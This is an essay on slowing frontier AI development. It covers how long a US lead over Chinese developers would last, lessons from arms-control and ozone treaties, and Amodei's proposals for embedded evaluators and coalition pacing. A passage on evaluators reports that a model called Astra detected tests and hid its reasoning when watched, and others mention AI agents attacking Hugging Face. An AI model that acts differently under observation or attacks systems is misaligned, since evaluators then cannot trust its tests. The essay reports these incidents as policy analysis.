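If American developers have a three-month lead and slow to half their normal pace (p = 0.5), independent Chinese developers continue at q = 1 and catch up in 3/(1 − 0.5) = 6 months. If 60% of the Chinese developers' pace comes from the leaders, that part also halves while the other 40% stays the same, so q = 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7 and they catch up in 3/(0.7 − 0.5) = 15 months. If all their progress comes from the leaders, q also falls to 0.5 and they never catch up.

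The table adds a lead of six and a half months, the middle of Epoch AI's range for cybersecurity. The shares in the first column are illustrative.

| Share of followers' pace that comes from leaders | Followers' pace (q) | Months to close a 3-month lead | Months to close a 6.5-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 6 | 13 |
| 30% | 0.85 | 8.6 | 18.6 |
| 60% | 0.7 | 15 | 32.5 |
| 90% | 0.55 | 60 | 130 |
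| All | 0.5 | never | never |

If American developers stopped completely instead of halving their pace, each of these times would also halve, except for the last row.

Nobody has a good estimate of the share in the first column, and it matters more than the other quantities. Moving it from 30% to 90% makes a three-month lead last seven times as long. The leaders choose p, and although researchers disagree about L, their estimates mostly fall between two and ten months. Doubling L only doubles how long the lead lasts.

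Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, used METR's data on the length of task that models can complete to estimate how fast both groups are moving. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, it found that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones, and that open models are 4.4 months behind. If the leaders' pace is 1, the followers' is 5.5/3.9, or about 1.4, and open models would catch up in about 11 months without any slowdown. I wouldn't put much weight on this estimate, because Mozilla campaigns for open models and the followers reached that pace while they had somebody to follow. We also need to know what q would become during a slowdown, and this estimate only measures it beforehand.

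*America First* proposes measuring what proportion of a new foreign model depends on the public capabilities of American ones. The most direct way would be to post-train one copy of an open base model with answers from an American model and another copy without them, then compare the results. Chinese developers could do this best, since they know what data they used, but they have little reason to publish the answer. Outsiders could also watch what happens when an American company blocks Chinese users or delays a model. If progress then slowed more at the companies that lost access than at others, that would suggest dependence, but one such episode would prove little because so many other things change from month to month. The independent researcher Gavin Leech has published a rough breakdown of where Kimi K3's abilities came from, but *America First* says it is unclear how confident Leech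 is in it.

In the calculation, borrowed progress also slows at once, but in practice followers can keep distilling the models that leaders have already released. A Chinese company three months behind still has three months of American progress to absorb, even if no American company releases anything new. So a follower that depends entirely on the leaders might well catch up with their public models, contrary to the last row of the table, but it would struggle to pass them.

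### Could the United States pace alone?

*America First* uses this dependence to argue that the United States might not need China's agreement. It notes that some people claim both that Chinese developers copy American models and that China will overtake the United States if American developers slow down, which seem to conflict. If Chinese progress follows American progress, then slowing American progress could slow everyone's, and Washington could act much faster alone than through a treaty. The paper calls this speculation without much empirical grounding.

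The argument works only if Chinese developers can't take over the lead, which is a weaker claim than that they copy everything. The gap in computing power supports the weaker claim, as do the low odds Lin gave his own industry, although he presumably assumed that American companies would not slow down.

A more serious problem is that slowing releases is different from slowing research. *America First* suggests that American companies could release new capabilities more slowly without slowing their internal progress nearly as much, which would preserve their lead. Slower releases would also deprive Chinese developers of material to distil. But the signers of *Pacing the Frontier* are worried about AI systems speeding up research inside the companies. Delaying releases wouldn't prevent that speedup, and might make it harder for outsiders to notice. If the companies slowed their internal research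 instead, they would address the signers' worry but give up some of the lead that makes acting alone attractive.

However, American developers could speed up again if they saw Chinese ones getting close. A unilateral slowdown is therefore less risky than the calculation suggests, provided they can see the gap and respond before it closes. With a three-month lead, they would have to decide early, because planning and training a frontier model can take longer than that. They would also have to agree to slow down together, because if only Anthropic did, Chinese developers could still learn from OpenAI and Google.

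I think the United States could probably slow down alone for several months, and perhaps for a year or two, without losing its lead. That is long enough to test safety methods or to negotiate. Planning on a longer slowdown would mean guessing how much of Chinese developers' progress depends on American progress, which nobody has measured.

### What open weights change

A slowdown at the frontier wouldn't affect open-weight models that are already public, because developers can't recall the weights or make users keep the safeguards. The nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the cyberattack or risky biology tasks it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. A developer that wants its safeguards to last has to build them into the model before release, as Moonshot tried to do by leaving cyberattack material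 out of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training.

Open weights are therefore a form of leakage, the movement of restricted activity to places or developers outside an agreement. If American companies withhold a model or charge more for it, their customers can switch to a Chinese one, as many already have. @IT reports that Chinese models' share of business use on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models, rose from 4.5% in early 2025 to 63% in the first week of July 2026.

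An American slowdown wouldn't keep today's best capabilities out of public hands for long. A follower three months behind needs 3/q months to reach the leaders' current level, where q is the fraction of its current pace that it maintains. That is three months if its pace doesn't depend on the leaders' and six if its pace halves along with theirs. In this example, halving the American pace delays open-weight models with today's frontier capabilities by at most three months. The slowdown would have a larger effect on capabilities that nobody has built yet.

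Today's capabilities are already a serious concern for cybersecurity. Software makers often publish the code that fixes a flaw before the update reaches users, and an attacker who understands the fix can work out the flaw. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued that the dispute over access to Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, no longer matters because of advances like these. I think "moot" goes too far while open models remain months behind, because defenders can use those months to find and repair flaws. But AISI warned that defenders have less time to prepare as the gap narrows, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just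 four months*.

Defenders use open models too. When Hugging Face came under attack, the safeguards on closed American models blocked its requests as dangerous, so the company used Z.ai's open model GLM instead. Withdrawing open models, if that were possible, would have left Hugging Face worse off.

The hardware needed to run large models also limits this leakage. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's recommended set-up for running it needs at least 64 AI chips. Few criminals own that much hardware. They can rent access from a company that does, but that company can keep records and turn customers away. The best open model that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below the top of the index Mozilla used, so the models hardest to control are also much weaker.

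Hardware matters even more for recursive self-improvement. Downloading a model's weights does not provide the data centres needed to run thousands of copies as researchers and test their ideas. Moonshot or Alibaba could attempt this, and their chances of success would depend more on how many chips they could get than on whose weights were public.

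## What happened to earlier treaties that major powers stayed out of?

Earlier treaties have survived the absence of a major power, but they rarely stopped that power from doing what it wanted. A 1963 treaty ended most nuclear testing in the atmosphere, but China did not sign it and still built a bomb. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, was more successful. It restricted trade with outsiders and paid developing countries to comply, and China and India joined within five years. That success would be hard to repeat with frontier AI, which, like nuclear weapons, could give an outsider military power.

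### The treaties China rejected in the 1960s

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain exploded 231 nuclear weapons in the atmosphere between 1953 and 1958, and the fallout alarmed people around the world. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) describes how the three governments tried for years to ban all tests but failed, mainly because they disagreed about inspections. An underground explosion can look like an earthquake, so the Americans wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. President Kennedy would have considered five or six visits a year, but the Soviets would accept no more than three. Their leader, Nikita Khrushchev, later wrote that inspectors would have discovered how weak his country was. In August 1963 the three governments settled for a partial ban, which prohibited tests in the air, in space and under water but allowed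 them underground.

China was one of Kennedy's main reasons for wanting a treaty. He feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and his advisers hoped a ban would at least isolate China if it went ahead and built them. China denounced the treaty before the three powers had even signed it. Its foreign ministry's *Chinese Government Statement on the Complete Prohibition and Total Destruction* proposed instead that every country destroy its nuclear weapons and, as one of the first steps, end all tests, including underground ones. The proposal went much further than the treaty, but China had been building its own test site since about 1960, and it exploded its first bomb there on 16 October 1964. In a statement that day, *The Atomic Bomb, Statement of the Government* (1964), the Chinese government called the treaty a "big fraud" meant to preserve the three powers'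 nuclear monopoly.

This accusation had some basis. An article in War on the Rocks, based on declassified documents, reports that Kennedy's officials thought a ban was worthwhile even if the Soviets cheated, because it could freeze their adversaries' progress in the most important weapons. A country that had not yet tested a weapon would have lost far more from such a freeze than the Soviet Union. Chinese critics of Amodei's essay made a similar complaint in 2026.

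The treaty contained no penalty for staying out, but the Kennedy administration considered using force against China's nuclear program. Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, found that officials drew up contingency plans for air attacks on Chinese nuclear sites and discussed a commando raid with the government in Taiwan. They also sounded out Khrushchev about joint action, but he wasn't interested. In late 1963 a State Department official, Robert Johnson, concluded that a Chinese bomb would not greatly threaten American interests, and the next administration let the test go ahead. American intelligence analysts had expected a plutonium bomb and were surprised when China used uranium, so an attack might have missed important facilities.

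The Limited Test Ban Treaty was still useful without China. China and France both stayed out and tested in the atmosphere for years, but the superpowers, which had done most of the atmospheric testing, stopped. Because fallout accumulates, a ban that covered most of it was worth having. The treaty did much less to limit the weapons themselves. The superpowers moved their tests underground, where, as Burr and Montford point out, testing became routine.

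The Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968. It allows countries that tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 to keep their arsenals and bars other members from acquiring any. China could have joined and kept its weapons, but it called the treaty discriminatory and stayed out. France also stayed out. Neither could block the treaty, which took effect in 1970 after the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and forty other states had ratified it, as its terms required.

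While outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, China did more damage to it than to the test ban. In the early 1980s it gave Pakistan a basic bomb design and highly enriched uranium, according to *Integrating a Rising Power into Global Nonproliferation Regimes* (Medeiros, 2002), which draws on interviews with officials on both sides. Pakistan was China's ally against India, and a nuclear-armed Pakistan would keep India occupied.

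China finally joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in March 1992. It had already accepted similar obligations separately, so Chinese officials thought membership would require little more of them. The superpowers had begun to cut their arsenals, many developing countries had joined, and some Chinese strategists worried that Japan or Taiwan might build a bomb. China's nuclear industry wanted American reactors, which Washington would not sell to a non-member. China's leaders were also trying to end the isolation that followed the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. France's decision to join, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *After 2 Decades, France to Sign Nuclear Weapons Pact* (1991), left China as the only major nuclear power outside the treaty. Medeiros thinks this affected the timing of China's decision more than the decision itself.

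Joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not guarantee how China would behave. In the mid-1990s a Chinese company sold Pakistan 5,000 magnets for machines that enrich uranium. The United States suspended export loans for projects in China for three months, and in May 1996 China promised to stop helping nuclear facilities that international inspectors could not visit. American officials found no evidence that China's central government had known about the sale. A government that signs an AI agreement would likewise need to know what its companies were doing.

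### The Montreal Protocol

In 1987, governments agreed in Montreal to cut production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. China and India stayed out. Both expected many millions of households to buy their first refrigerator, and thought the rich countries that had caused the problem should pay to fix it. They used few CFCs at the time, but growth in their use could eventually have cancelled out much of the members' cuts.

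The Montreal Protocol made staying out expensive by restricting trade with non-members. The original text, given in the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4*, required members to stop importing the controlled chemicals from non-members within a year of the protocol taking effect. Members also had to list products containing the chemicals and then ban imports of those products from non-members. At first, only developing-country members had to stop exporting the chemicals to non-members. The amended text, also from the Ozone Secretariat, extended that ban to every member from 1993, so non-members risked losing suppliers as well as customers.

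These penalties depended more on whether a state complied than on whether it had signed. A non-member could keep trading if the members found that it fully complied and it supplied the data to prove it. The amended text also counts a state as a non-member for any chemical whose controls it has not accepted. According to a government note from the Global Atmosphere Division, after the members extended the controls in London in 1990, they had until May 1993 to ratify the changes or submit the required data, or they would face a trade ban on the newly added chemicals.

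Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person a year also had ten extra years to meet the limits. The original protocol included this grace period, but China and India still did not join. At London the members added a fund to cover developing countries' extra costs of switching to other chemicals, with $160 million for the first three years and a further $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in June 1991 and India a year later, and eventually every member of the United Nations did.

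Economists call such transfers side payments, because they come on top of whatever a country gains from the agreement itself. It is hard to say how much the fund influenced China and India, because they joined after the members offered money but also just as the trade bans began to take effect. Either measure might have been too weak alone.

The protocol also had a sensible condition for entering into force. Eleven states that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's 1986 use of the chemicals had to ratify it first. The first members could therefore be sure they would not be acting almost alone, and no named country had a veto.

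Membership in the Montreal Protocol did not guarantee compliance either. In 2018, atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again, and others later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell after the discovery. Members could detect the violation because the chemical stays in the atmosphere, where anyone can sample it.

### A treaty that 44 states can block

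The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions, including the underground ones that the 1963 treaty allowed. Its condition for entering into force is far stricter than Montreal's. Reaching Critical Will's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)* explains that the treaty must be ratified by 44 named states, chosen because they had nuclear power or research reactors and took part in the negotiating body. The aim was to include every state that might be able to build a bomb.

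Thirty years later, the test ban treaty is still not in force. Nine of the 44 countries that must ratify it have not done so, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026), among them the United States, China, India, Pakistan and North Korea. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, when opponents doubted that anyone could verify compliance and wanted to keep the option of testing. China signed but has not ratified while the United States holds out. India objected that the treaty set no deadline for the nuclear powers to disarm, and Pakistan would not sign before India. Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023, saying it wanted to match the US position.

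Under this rule, ratifications from outside the 44 required countries do not bring the treaty closer to taking effect. Global Issues' *UN chief appeals for countries to sign nuclear test-ban treaty* (2021) reported 170 ratifications, with eight of the 44 still missing. A later statement published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reports 178, with nine of the 44 missing.

Nuclear testing has mostly stopped even though the treaty is not in force. Russia has not tested since Soviet times, and the United States last did so in 1992. Since China's last test, in July 1996, only India, Pakistan and North Korea have tested. The treaty binds nobody until all 44 states ratify it, but most of them have decided that they are better off not testing anyway. As in the five-developer example, an all-or-nothing rule did not prevent restraint by the others. However, the treaty's on-site inspections can't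 begin until it is in force.

China's decision to stop nuclear testing is the most relevant part of this history for AI, because China accepted a limit while it was behind. It had carried out 45 tests, while the United States had carried out more than a thousand. Gill and Medeiros, in *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies*, call this the first time China agreed in a multilateral treaty to cap its own weapons capabilities under verifiable conditions, and they report deep misgivings among its weapons scientists. By early 1996 China was the only country still testing. Its neighbours in Central Asia complained about pollution from the test site, and the non-nuclear countries, which China liked to think it led, wanted the tests to end.

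Japan also used money. After a Chinese test in May 1995, it suspended the grants in its aid programme, and some analysts believed that China called off a test that autumn to avoid further cuts. But China tested again in 1996, and Japan left its much larger loans in place. Once China had stopped testing and signed the treaty, the two governments began negotiating a loan package of about $5.3 billion. Japanese money may have affected the timing, but China's image in the developing world seems to have mattered more.

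### Following missile rules without joining

The United States and six allies created the Missile Technology Control Regime in April 1987, according to the US government's *Missile Technology Controls* (2006). It is an informal arrangement, not a treaty, and members apply its guidelines through their own export laws. The guidelines are strictest for missiles that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres.

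China had no part in writing the missile export rules. Medeiros writes that Chinese officials objected that the rules covered missiles, which China made well and cheaply, but not the strike aircraft that the United States sold in large numbers. President Yang Shangkun quoted a proverb in which magistrates may start fires while ordinary people may not even light a lamp.

The United States wanted China to follow the guidelines anyway. In June 1991, after learning of Chinese missile deals with Pakistan, it imposed sanctions on two Chinese companies and stopped approving satellite exports for launch on Chinese rockets. That November, Secretary of State James Baker went to Beijing and obtained a promise, though Chinese negotiators insisted on saying that China "intends to observe" the guidelines rather than "will observe" them. The sanctions ended in early 1992, after China put its promise in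 a letter.

The two governments had not agreed on what the promise covered. China advertised its M-11 missile as able to carry 800 kilograms for 290 kilometres, just under the 300-kilometre limit. The Americans replied that it would fly further than the limit with a 500-kilogram load. Baker told Congress that the promise included the M-11, but years later he acknowledged that it probably hadn't.

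China repeated its promise in 1994 and the United States again lifted sanctions, but China apparently broke both promises, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American nonprofit. In November 2000 China made a third, more detailed version of the promise. In return, the United States waived sanctions over past sales and reopened the way for American satellites to fly on Chinese rockets (Scoblic, 2000, *China Issues Missile Export Pledge; U.S. Says It Will Waive Sanctions*).

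The third promise at least led to a law. Gordon's *China Issues Missile Export Controls* (2002) reports that in August 2002 China published a list of missile technology that companies could not export without permission. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Missile Technology Control Regime* (2011) says that China borrowed from the regime's guidelines when it wrote these rules, although China was not a member. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Glance* says that members rejected China's 2004 application because they suspected Chinese companies of still supplying missile technology, but that China no longer sells complete missile systems.

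Membership might not have produced better behaviour. China did join the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which sets rules for nuclear exports, and then insisted on building two reactors in Pakistan that the rules would have prohibited. According to the Arms Control Association's *Does China Belong in the Missile Technology Control Regime?*, China argued that it had announced the plan three weeks before joining.

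Medeiros found that American pressure achieved much more on nuclear exports than on missiles. Chinese officials had come to believe that the spread of nuclear weapons endangered China, but few accepted that missile sales were wrong. They treated missile restraint as a favour to Washington, and partly relaxed it when Washington displeased them, especially by selling arms to Taiwan. If Chinese officials came to see pacing as a favour to America, they could withdraw it in the same way.

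### Would the same tools work for AI?

The table compares frontier AI with the activities these agreements tried to limit. The entries for AI are judgements.

| Activity | Can others see it? | Are there substitutes? | Does an outsider gain militarily? | How soon can an outsider do harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making CFCs | Yes, in the air, though finding the source takes time | Yes, for most uses | No | Over decades |
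| Testing nuclear weapons | Yes, except small underground tests | Computer simulation, for countries with enough test data | Yes | China tested 14 months after the 1963 signing |
| Exporting missiles | Complete missiles usually, parts rarely | Strike aircraft | The buyer does, and the seller gains influence | Within months of a sale |
| Developing frontier AI | Releases and large data centres, but not the research inside them | Older or narrower models, for some uses | Possibly a great deal | Within months |

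After the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, testing moved underground. An AI agreement that limited only model releases would risk a similar result, because companies could continue their research internally. Limiting the research itself would require access to data centres and training records. Chinese leaders might refuse inspections, as Khrushchev did, because inspectors would learn exactly how far behind their country was.

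The Montreal Protocol's trade penalties ended for outside countries that complied with its terms, which gave those countries a reason to comply. American chip controls apply regardless of what Chinese developers do about safety, so they slow those developers without rewarding restraint. Members of an agreement to pace AI development could follow the Montreal rule by offering chips to developers that accept the limits.

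The import bans would be harder to copy, because anyone can download an open-weight model without it passing through customs as a refrigerator does. The Montreal members also considered banning products made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as electronics that a factory had cleaned with CFCs, but decided this wasn't feasible. Software written with the help of a banned model would pose the same problem.

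Side payments would have to be far larger for AI. The ozone fund offered all developing countries together $240 million over three years, less than 1% of what Alibaba alone plans to invest in AI in the same length of time. The fund could be small because substitutes for CFCs existed and it paid only the extra cost of using them. A developer that gives up a more capable model has no equivalent substitute. Payment in chips or technology would be worth more to China than cash, but it could strengthen the capability the agreement was meant to limit. The satellite launches had the same drawback, since they brought business to the Chinese industry that also made missiles.

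Penalties and payments influenced China more when its motive was commercial than when its security was at stake. It gave up selling anti-ship missiles to Iran within months of American sanctions in 1987, and Medeiros thinks money was the main motive for those sales. It kept helping Pakistan's missile programme through several rounds of sanctions because Pakistan mattered to its security, and nobody persuaded it to give up its own nuclear weapons. By analogy, outside pressure might get a Chinese company to delay a release or hold back the weights of a model that is good at hacking. Such pressure is much less likely to get the Chinese government to accept second place in a technology it thinks could decide wars.

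An entry-into-force condition that named China would reassure Americans who fear slowing down alone, but it would also let Beijing decide whether the agreement took effect. Experience with the test-ban treaty suggests that any list of required countries should be very short. A Montreal-style condition could instead require a share of the world's AI computing power, without naming countries. The United States would probably still have a veto because it has so much of that computing power, but China might not.

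Adherence without membership looks more promising, since China could write the same limits into its own law without endorsing an American plan. The M-11 dispute shows that the two governments would first have to agree on how to test models. A model can stay below a capability threshold in one test and exceed it with more computing time or better tools, much as a missile flies further with a lighter load. Unless both governments use the same test under the same conditions, each could in good faith accuse the other of cheating.

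All these tools took years to work. China took about four years to join the Montreal Protocol, fifteen to publish missile controls and twenty-four to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The ozone layer thinned slowly enough for latecomers to help save it, but Pakistan acquired nuclear weapons in the meantime. The best Chinese AI models are only months behind the American ones, so an AI agreement would have to bring China in much faster than any of these did, or work without it at first.

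## How would a coalition that begins without China work?

A coalition that begins without China would slow its own companies by no more than their lead over Chinese ones, protect that lead with export controls on chips, and negotiate with Beijing from a position of strength. Dario Amodei proposed the best-known version in September 2026. It could probably gain some months for safety work, but not the year or two Amodei hopes for unless the lead grows much larger. It also gives Chinese developers little reason to slow down, because the controls would stay in place whatever they did.

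In January, Amodei said at Davos that American companies couldn't slow down because geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Challenges Jensen Huang's Vision of Global A.I. Integration* (2026). By September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wanted a slowdown anyway because AI had been speeding up AI research since about the summer and OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm of AI agents could hijack computers across the entire internet.

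In his plan, developers let outside evaluators work inside their companies, companies in democracies coordinate with one another, and democratic governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. These steps need not happen strictly in order.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In the first step, each frontier developer would give a team of outside evaluators the same ongoing access as its employees. The evaluators would get offices, badges and company laptops, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). They would check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents and help assess both finished models and how the company trains them. Amodei suggests METR for the job and compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators sometimes work alongside bank staff.

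Access to training matters because tests of finished models are becoming less reliable. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) describes how OpenAI's model Astra detected that it was in a test about half the time, and wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. Evaluators who had watched the training would have had more evidence, though they might still have been unsure.

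Evaluators could also show outsiders that a slowdown is real. OpenAI and Anthropic had each temporarily changed their pace before Amodei's essay. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) these changes were a good first step, but said the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier".

Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution told the Los Angeles Times that outside auditing remains "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled" until companies settle and publish what they are committing to. A developer that invites evaluators in can also ask them to leave, whereas a bank can't dismiss its regulator. Amodei wants governments to require the other frontier companies to match Anthropic's commitment, which would partly solve this problem.

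The first step would do less to reassure China, because a Chinese official would have to take the word of an American nonprofit working inside an American company. To persuade Beijing that it was slowing down, the coalition would have to publish much of what the evaluators found or give access to somebody Beijing trusts. People worried about theft of American models would probably object to giving that access.

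### Which companies agreed, and to what

Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, counted all four of the biggest AI labs as endorsing a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September. Other reports mention only some of them, and the count depends on what qualifies as support. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns xAI, wrote "Dario is right", according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development*. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, said Amodei's essay pointed "towards the right path forward" but its details still needed work. Neither made a promise in his reply, but Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would give independent evaluators the same access as Anthropic.

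Outside those four, opinion was more divided. Microsoft's Satya Nadella supported embedded evaluators and deliberate pacing but warned against concentrating oversight in a few companies, according to The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate*. Mark Zuckerberg opposed an industry-wide slowdown. He argued that companies already have strong incentives to make their systems safe and pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse agent over safety concerns without demanding that its rivals do the same.

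| Company | Reply to the September essay | Embedded evaluators | Signed the White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Proposed the plan | Promised at once | Yes |
| OpenAI | Agreed | Promised to match Anthropic | Yes |
| Google | Agreed with the direction | No promise in Hassabis's reply | Yes |
| xAI | Agreed | No promise in Musk's reply | Yes |
| Microsoft | Agreed, with a warning about concentration | Supported the idea | No |
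| Meta | Opposed an industry-wide slowdown | No promise in Zuckerberg's reply | Yes |

Google, xAI and Meta accepted a weaker form of the first step when they signed the White House accord later that month. The accord calls for an independent external auditor but doesn't establish a common one or specify a testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor, and that auditor may see much less than someone with a staff badge would. None of the six agreed in the accord to slow down, so Amodei's second step remains almost entirely undone.

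### Agreements between rivals

In the second step, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI had already addressed the fear of slowing down alone in its own rules in 2025, when it said it might relax its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar ones.

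Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult, since a court could treat a joint slowdown as an illegal restriction of output. A safety motive might not protect the companies. In a 1978 Supreme Court case, the National Society of Professional Engineers defended a rule against price competition among its members by arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Court rejected the idea that competition itself was the problem, and added that an exception for dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the Sherman Act.

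Each company may still slow down on its own, and all of them may lobby for the same law. Sharing safety research or agreeing on how to test models carries less antitrust risk, because the companies can still compete on how quickly they improve their models. The risk is greatest for an agreed timetable or a cap on training, which are also the measures most necessary for pacing. Altman said that OpenAI needn't wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. He was right about evaluators, but his point doesn't extend to a joint limit on the pace of development.

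An antitrust exemption has opponents in democracies too. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, objected to rules "written by a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver". His complaint resembles the Chinese objection to a club that writes its rules before inviting anyone. An American waiver also wouldn't protect companies from competition authorities in Europe, so a coalition of democracies might need several waivers.

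A law that set the same limits for every developer would avoid most of this and also bind Meta. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed compulsory tests for models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research that could accelerate the other three. A government could block a model that failed, much as the US Federal Aviation Administration can ground an unsafe aircraft.

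In September, governments showed little sign of going further. Hsiao (2026), in *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*, reported that European governments also said halting AI was not an option. Amodei had not asked for a halt, since he wants companies to keep training models. But a second step that relies on governments can't make much progress while the American president thinks it helps China.

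### A slowdown no longer than the lead

In his September essay, Amodei says any slowdown by American companies should be "limited by the lead" they have over authoritarian regimes, chiefly the Chinese Communist Party (quoted in Shultz, 2026, *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*). If the companies slowed by more than their lead, he argues, Chinese projects that had not slowed down would overtake them. Those projects would then run the risks the Americans had been trying to avoid, and if they succeeded, China could dominate democracies militarily.

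The lead therefore gives developers time to work on safety. Amodei thinks extra time would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too simple to deceive anyone or act on their own, and studying them would have taught researchers little about alignment. Researchers can learn far more from today's models. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities, if used well, could greatly reduce the chance of something going seriously wrong.

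By his own rule, however, a 12-month delay requires a 12-month lead, assuming that Chinese developers keep up their pace. Public estimates in autumn 2026 put the lead at about three months overall and six or seven in cybersecurity. Slowing down more gently doesn't increase the total delay a lead allows. A company that works at half speed for six months makes three months' progress, so it uses up a three-month lead and delays its work by three months.

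Export controls are supposed to supply the rest. Anthropic's *2028*, published in May 2026, argued that the United States and its allies might "lock in a 12-24 month lead" by stopping Chinese companies from evading the controls and distilling American models. Amodei's extra year or two would use up almost exactly that lead. Anthropic cited an analysis that Huawei would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The company expected this advantage to compound, because a company with more chips can run more experiments and find more ways to improve its models.

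The timing is a problem because the slowdown would have to begin before tighter controls had most of their effect. Anthropic described a lead that the United States might have by 2028, while Amodei feared a dangerous swarm of agents within a year of September 2026. Observer reported that by January the Trump administration had instead eased restrictions on chip exports, partly because of lobbying by Nvidia's Jensen Huang.

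Anthropic's emphasis changed over the year. In May it warned that a close race would push companies to release models without proper precautions and make governments reluctant to regulate them. It concluded that democracies should widen their lead and adopt AI faster. In September Amodei proposed using some of the lead to slow down. The two positions are compatible if the lead comes first, but a government could easily adopt the May policy and never the September one, because officials could always find a reason to want a bigger lead before slowing down.

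Amodei also wrote that coordinated pacing needn't sacrifice America's lead. That can be true only if Chinese developers slow down too, by agreement or because they have less American progress to copy. Otherwise the coalition gives up its lead to gain time.

### Four agreements with China

For the third step, Amodei described four possible agreements with China and other rivals, in order of difficulty. The Los Angeles Times reported them as follows.

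- The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as producing biological weapons or helping users to do so.
- Governments could next agree to test models before release for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, possibly through a global standards body.
- A harder agreement would set a speed limit on recursive self-improvement.
- The hardest would be full pacing, or even a pause, with each participating government substantially limiting the overall rate of AI development.

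The first of these wouldn't slow anybody down. Amodei told CBS News that the two countries could probably sign a treaty on biological weapons because "even the Chinese don't want that", a remark Shultz found condescending. The second could delay individual releases, but research would continue. Only the last two would limit the pace of development, and they would need the kind of tools that the signers of *Pacing the Frontier* wanted the US government to help develop.

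Amodei argues that a speed limit could make AI development much safer, and that a country would lose little strategic advantage by going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast". He compares the limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles while leaving each side able to deter the other. But those treaties applied to two superpowers with enough weapons to destroy each other. A common speed limit on AI would preserve the gap between countries, and the one behind might not think its position was enough to deter the leader.

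In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (November 2026) summarized the third step as pursuing coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". He praised the White House for setting up a hotline with China to report AI incidents. On this account, progress in the safety talks would not lead to looser export controls.

### Anthropic's six weeks

The November 30 essay described the first measurable slowdown. Anthropic had moved the start of training for its next base model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve its security and alignment work. It would also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model for research meant to make later models more capable. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

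Anthropic's first slowdown pledge, in June, promised less. It applied only if every rival did the same, so it would probably never have taken effect. There is a respectable argument for such conditions. According to a report summarised by Fudan University, one laboratory pausing alone would fall behind without making the world much safer. The report therefore favoured a verified pause that well-resourced laboratories in several countries would begin together.

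The six-week delay seems to bear this out. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. An effect that small is plausible because Anthropic delayed the start of one training run while continuing its smaller-scale research. If another company would have reached a dangerous capability first anyway, Anthropic's delay doesn't change the date. The estimate is weak evidence of what would happen if every leading company delayed its training by six weeks, because no other coalition member would then be training on the original schedule.

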